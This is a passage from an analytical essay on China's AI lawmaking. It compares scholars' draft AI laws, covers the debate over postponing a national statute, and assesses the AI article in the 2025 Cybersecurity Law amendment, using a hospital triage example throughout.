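When nurses use the model, Article 72 allows its ranking to serve only as a reference, so a member of staff must decide. The patient can demand an explanation from the company but not from the hospital, which is only a user. If the patient dies waiting, the family could sue the company, or sue the hospital for its own fault. If the hospital instead offers patients its own triage service, it becomes a provider, and the presumption of fault for critical AI applies to it.

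| | Model Law | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for heavier duties | The product is on the negative list; developers of foundation models have extra duties in any case | Officials identify the system as critical AI |
| Approval before release | A permit if the product is listed; otherwise only a filing | None under this law; the company assesses risks itself and registers if officials designate the system |
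| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing departments under a coordination mechanism |
| Training on copyrighted text | No rule in version 1.0; fair use and a statutory licence proposed with version 2.0 | Free of charge under the conditions of Article 24 |
| Patient's rights when staff use the model | No right to an explanation | An explanation from the company; human review if AI alone decided |
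| Liability for harm | Developers and providers that breach their duties pay unless they prove they were not at fault | Providers pay if they breached their duties; providers of critical AI pay unless they prove they were not at fault |

The most important difference for patients is when officials act. Under the Model Law, a triage product on the negative list could not reach hospitals until officials had approved it. Under the 2024 scholars' draft, hospitals could use the product for months before officials designated it, and a patient injured in that time might not benefit from the presumption. But if the negative list mistakenly omitted triage, the Model Law would require no permit, while officials under the scholars' draft could designate the product without first amending a list.

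### Criticism of the draft

Zhou Hui came closest to criticising the 2024 scholars' draft directly when defending the negative list by objecting to unclear risk levels. Zhou did not name the draft, but the objection fits Article 50 well. Zhang Linghan partly answered it in an essay in the same collection, saying that regulators would publish guidelines on grading and revise them as the technology and its uses changed. Cheng thought that a basic AI law should be "coarse rather than fine" and leave detail to rules for each industry. This is sensible for computing power, where any figure would soon be out of date, but harder to defend when the same vague category decides who has to prove fault in court.

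Wang and colleagues judged the draft more favorably, despite their apparent ties to the Model Law, and credited it with lowering barriers to entry while keeping stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. McLellan and colleagues treated both drafts as conceptual models to aid discussion and expected each to inform the eventual law.

### The Zhejiang University draft of 2026

Cheng had also reported that small AI companies knew little about the existing rules, and that treating all companies alike could favor large ones. The essay recommended simpler filings for small firms. The 2024 scholars' draft offers them computing power and public data, but does not generally relax its duties for them.

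A team at Zhejiang University released a draft AI bill on 24 September 2026. The team visited more than 20 companies and cut its text from 174 articles to 99. Scholars interviewed for 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the bill responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

The central idea of Zhejiang University's expert draft is that risk comes from a mismatch between a system and its task. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, explained the scheme in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). The bill grades a system's power to act on four levels, from assisting people to acting autonomously. It also uses four levels for "cognitive maturity", which includes accuracy and the ability to recognise unusual inputs. The task's impact has three levels, which makes 48 combinations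 in all.

Parts of the bill resemble the earlier drafts. It presumes that tasks involving life and health, personal freedom or dignity have a high impact, much like Article 50 of the 2024 scholars' draft, and adds others such as education and employment. Sun also described market entry conditions that become stricter as the potential harm increases, which is closer to the Model Law's permits. The bill bans some applications outright, as Yang had wanted in 2024.

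According to Sun, matching gives graded supervision, market entry and the division of responsibility a common basis. In principle, several regulators could use one assessment, and a company could launch a low-impact product after few steps. Small firms would gain most, since they can least afford compliance staff. But the savings depend on agencies accepting each other's results. The assessment could also become a burden, because it covers one version of a system in one use and setting, so the company must repeat it when the system or the task changes.

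The scheme suits the hospital fairly well because it separates a model that suggests a ranking to a nurse from one that assigns places in the queue by itself. In a similar example, Sun said that AI can analyse medical images quickly but is poorly suited to handling difficult cases alone, and that a system that performs poorly should move to simpler tasks.

The bill also addresses training data, according to 财新网. The team did its research alongside work on two local regulations for Hangzhou. One of them would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data, 黄 (2026) reported in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见*. But a city cannot add exceptions to the national Copyright Law, so Hangzhou could at most tell its own officials to be lenient.

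Sun acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the assessments would fit existing liability rules. Until the drafters define a mismatch, a company cannot tell from its grades whether it may launch its product.

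## Targeted rules first: the deferral and the 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment

Problems like the Zhejiang team's trouble in defining a mismatch make some Chinese legal scholars want to postpone a national statute. Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at the CASS Institute of Law, made the best case for this in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi argued that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, whereas rules for one field can be precise. China had already used such rules to deal with recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the abuse of facial recognition. Meanwhile, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes could supply the experience a national law would need.

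The two earlier drafts by scholars lend this argument some support. The scholars could be as specific as they liked, yet they set no thresholds for the negative list or for critical AI.

Zhi does want a comprehensive law eventually, once lawmakers understand three things:

- how AI develops, including the regularities behind its changes
- how industries use it in practice, which determines what a law should regulate and how strictly
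- how the existing rules and their enforcement work

Zhi gave no test for when lawmakers know enough. They will gain experience with AI's uses and with regulating them, but a technology that keeps changing may never show stable regularities, so requiring such regularities before legislating could justify waiting indefinitely. Several experts interviewed for Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) raised the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to regulate early, when its risks are hard to foresee, and harder to regulate once the risks are clear.

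Pilots have worked in China before. Wang and colleagues describe how rules for autonomous driving and financial AI grew from local experiments into national standards. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) described local AI legislation as exploratory work for later safety rules. 黄 reported that Hangzhou's draft regulation, open for comment until 27 August 2026, would also limit liability for open-source data, grade the safety of open-source technology and set norms for using AI in public decisions.

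But Zhi counted intellectual property and the division of liability among the most important gaps in the current rules, and national law largely governs both. Hangzhou could not, for example, test a presumption of fault for a few years and report the results.

Evidence that targeted rules work is also thin. National labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. A later survey by a team at an unnamed university found that users' scepticism towards content of unknown origin had risen by nearly 40%, according to Procuratorate Daily. In one fake-news case, the team traced those responsible in 12 hours instead of the usual 72. The newspaper also reported that many short videos, posts and livestreams still carried no label.

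### The case for a framework law

Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, gave Legal Daily a different answer in the same interview. Dai wanted lawmakers to concentrate on a two-layer framework. The *issues framework* would guide or require everyone in the industry to attend to important social values and rights. The *governance framework* would set out who decides each matter and by what procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, merges the two scholars' answers without naming them, which hides the difference.

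Dai's proposal partly meets the objection that a broad statute would be vague. A framework law could leave the details of hospital triage to health officials and still be exact about which body decides. Zhang Linghan had proposed a similar statute of general provisions in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (2024), with regulation improved step by step because AI's development is uncertain. Xu and Zhang also favoured a general law combined with specific ones, and these scholars treat uncertainty as a reason to keep the statute general rather than to do without one.

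The governance layer would be the hardest to write because officials would have to decide which agencies give up power to which others, a question largely left open in both scholars' drafts. Without that layer, a framework law would be little more than a policy statement.

Others think the present arrangement already causes too many problems. Wang Yi, who also works at the CASS Institute of Law, argued in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's scattered rules lack a common purpose, so they leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang Yi proposed a dedicated AI law built around trust.

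Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, wrote in *China's new AI rules* that earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on ethics, human-like AI and agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Three new measures in 2026 were meant to fill these gaps. The additions support Zhi's claim that targeted rules can adapt quickly, but they also give companies three more documents to reconcile with the other rules.

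The low rank of agency rules causes particular trouble in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Procuratorate Daily, explained that judges can use the 2023 generative AI rules to help determine what care a company owed, but cannot rely on them directly to decide whether training on a book infringes copyright. Zeng proposed revising the Copyright Law and issuing judicial interpretations and guiding cases, none of which requires an AI statute. Zhi also wants to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank eventually. Both sides therefore accept that agency rules rank too low, which is probably the strongest complaint about them, but disagree about whether to fix this in one statute or piece by piece.

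Academic opinion may have moved a little towards Zhi. In 2024 the editors of the essay collection on the need for an AI law wrote that the mainstream view among scholars favoured faster legislation. In October 2026 Procuratorate Daily reported a preliminary consensus against both a single comprehensive law and leaving the technology unregulated. Dai's framework and Zhi's sequence would fit that consensus equally well.

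### Why the government put the law off

The State Council's published 2025 plan does not explain why it no longer lists the AI law by title. At least four explanations are plausible, and all involve some inference.

| Explanation | Official evidence | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy and catching up with US models | The government softened its generative AI rules between the April 2023 draft and the July 2023 final text | That the same concern delayed the AI law |
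| Unsettled technology | Legislators and the justice minister promised more research on AI legislation | That they thought AI was changing too fast for a statute |
| Competition among agencies | Ministries must negotiate bills that affect each other's work | That a dispute held up this bill |
| Ordinary slowness | Dated records of earlier laws | That the AI law was on a similar course |

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind and the economy is weak, and tightens it when it feels strong. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, in a year when the economy grew by only 3.1%. The government then softened its draft rules on generative AI after criticism from scholars and lobbying by companies such as Baidu. Singer and Sheehan see the delay of the AI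 law as part of the same push for growth. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) similarly linked the legislature's caution to rivalry with the United States and industry's calls for growth.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. The cabinet first put the law on its legislative plan in June 2023, when youth unemployment reached 21.3%, and kept it there in 2024. It dropped the law from the plan in May 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that restored leaders' confidence. Singer and Sheehan can reply that the economy was still weak in 2025, when venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. But a weak economy is a reason to avoid only a strict law. Zhang Linghan used the same fear of falling behind to argue for a statute that would lighten companies' duties.

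Zhi's interview is the clearest statement of the view that the technology is too unsettled for a comprehensive law. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer cited in Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), also thought such a law was not ready and that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical. A China Daily commentary interpreted the word "interim" in the title of the 2023 generative AI rules as leaving room for a fuller law once the technology matures. This explanation fits the 2025 plan well, but not the promises of faster work in 2026, since AI had hardly settled by then. Officials may have decided they had learned enough about regulating it.

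Chinese agencies compete over AI policy, but nobody has shown that this rivalry delayed the law. Singer and Sheehan write that the science ministry led AI policy from 2017, the Cyberspace Administration overtook it after 2020, and the National Development and Reform Commission then gained influence. As evidence they cite the 2023 generative AI rules, which the Commission signed second of seven agencies. The order of signatures in China roughly reflects each agency's power. The science ministry prepared the unpublished framework draft of the AI law, but in 2026 the Commission and the justice ministry made the main public statements about the law. That could mean one agency displaced another, or simply that the work had moved to other departments.

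The Cybersecurity Law shows that the legislature can take years to pass a law without any change of policy. According to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025), the law first appeared as a backup project in the Standing Committee's 2012 plan, was missing in 2013 and returned in 2014. It had its first reading in 2015 and passed in November 2016. By late 2026, the AI law had waited about three and a half years since its first listing, which is slow but not unusual.

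Slow lawmaking alone can explain why there was still no bill in 2026, but not why the cabinet replaced the AI law's title with a looser phrase, since the cabinet kept the equally slow Telecommunications Law on its preparatory list. Doubts about whether a statute was ready seem the most likely reason for the change, because the new phrase allowed for smaller measures and the legislature passed one within six months. Economic caution probably influenced the content officials would accept more than it influenced the timetable.

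### How AI entered the Cybersecurity Law

The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law began as an effort to revise penalties and make the law consistent with newer data laws. The Party's cyberspace office consulted the public on it in September 2022 and again in March and April 2025. The Standing Committee gave the bill its first reading on 8–12 September 2025, and that draft contained nothing on AI, according to Caixin Global.

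The legislature then asked provinces, central departments, research institutions and the public for comments. In a report submitted on 24 October, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee said that some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public wanted the law to respond to the rapid development of AI. The committee did not list central government departments among them, though it did list them when explaining the changes to penalties. This suggests that the idea came from the legislature and its consultation rather than from a ministry. However, cyberspace officials attended the committee's article-by-article review on 28 September, so they had a chance to influence the text.

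Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, described the AI provisions to reporters on 23 October, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). The Standing Committee adopted the amendment five days later, effective 1 January 2026. The draft used for the September consultation had no AI article, so the public could suggest one but not comment on its wording.

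Lawmakers changed that wording during the October session. The committee's text called on the state to "innovate" in AI safety supervision and to promote AI's healthy development. The final text omits the phrase about innovating in supervision and adds one about promoting AI's application.

### What Article 20 does

All the tasks in Article 20 are tasks for the state.

| Subject | What the state is to do | What the article leaves open |
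|---|---|---|
| Research | Support basic AI research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms | How much to spend, and through which ministry |
| Infrastructure | Promote the building of training data resources and computing power | Whether developers may train on copyrighted works |
| Ethics | Improve ethical norms for AI | What the norms require and who must follow them |
| Safety | Strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision | Which systems to cover, and with what powers |
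| Use | Promote the application and healthy development of AI | What to do when promotion conflicts with safety |
| Cybersecurity | Support new ways of managing cybersecurity and use technologies such as AI to improve protection | Whether network operators must adopt them |

The article's second paragraph, on cybersecurity, comes mostly from the former Article 18. That article, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 18*, had the state support new management methods and use new network technologies for protection. The legislature moved that sentence to Article 20 and added AI.

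Article 20 gives companies no new duties. It does not require them to assess a model, file it with the government, explain its decisions or keep a person in charge. It creates no regulator and does not say which existing agency should supervise AI.

Article 20 also carries no penalty. The amendment's rewritten penalty clauses list the articles whose breach they punish, and Article 20 is not among them. The amendment does set fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious security failures. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported the tougher penalties alongside the AI provisions, so a reader could easily connect the two.

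Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* concluded that Article 20 sets no detailed compliance obligations but gives later AI regulations a basis in statute. That basis is narrow because the article does not authorise permits or larger fines. An agency could cite it when writing new safety rules, but the usual limits on departmental rules still apply. According to Xinhua, Standing Committee member Hao Ping wanted a legal framework to make AI meet security standards, along with continuous monitoring to promote transparency and accountability. Article 20 covers the monitoring but does not mention transparency or accountability.

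Foreign readers may also think the article is narrower than it is. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the additions as state support for using AI in cybersecurity and for making AI secure. The clauses on research, data and computing power go well beyond security and resemble a much shorter version of the promotion chapter in the 2024 scholars' draft.

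### The hospital after the amendment

Article 20 would not directly change anything for the hospital that uses a general-purpose model to sort patients. It would not require the hospital to get a permit or make a filing, or give a patient whom the model ranked too low a right to an explanation or compensation.

Other parts of the Cybersecurity Law apply if the hospital runs its own network. If it neglected its security duties and caused a large leak of patient records, the authorities could fine it between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. They could not fine it under those provisions merely because the model put a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue. The amendment also requires network operators to follow the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law when they handle personal data, which they already had to do.

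The targeted measures of 2026 could affect the hospital more. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that, under the framework for AI agents, high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls. Users must also keep the final decision. A program that assigns places in the queue by itself seems to be an agent, but a model that only suggests a ranking to a nurse may not count as one.

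The new ethics measures require applicants to submit their data sources, algorithms, intended uses and a risk assessment before a project begins, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The review body has 30 days to decide and can suspend the project later if the risks change. If the measures cover the triage project, a review body would have to examine it before the system went into use, which neither Article 20 nor the 2024 scholars' draft guarantees. A patient would still depend mainly on general liability law for compensation.

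### A stopgap rulebook and a "tailored" approach

A month after the amendment passed, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) reported that China's internet authorities were weighing a temporary AI rulebook while the full law remained on hold. The headline's "prepares" is stronger than the report's "weighing". MLex presented the news as its own reporting rather than an official announcement, so it is weaker evidence than the published plans.

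Such a rulebook could collect scattered duties and reduce duplication, but it could create permits only if the State Council issued it. The measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI may have made the rulebook less urgent, though nothing connects them to the plan that MLex described.

In April 2026 Wang Hongyu, the legislative official whose 2024 speech had suggested a long wait, published an article based on that speech in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) found new priorities within broadly unchanged thinking. MLex describes Wang as a division chief, a position close to the work but without the power to decide when a bill goes forward. The article does not state the Standing Committee's position.

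The planning agency was more explicit about how the two kinds of legislation would fit together. At its November press conference, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in its department for innovation and high technology, said the government would draw on its experience of governing AI for the comprehensive law and at the same time speed up legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, Caixin reported. Under this plan, officials could start on the statute before finishing the targeted rules.
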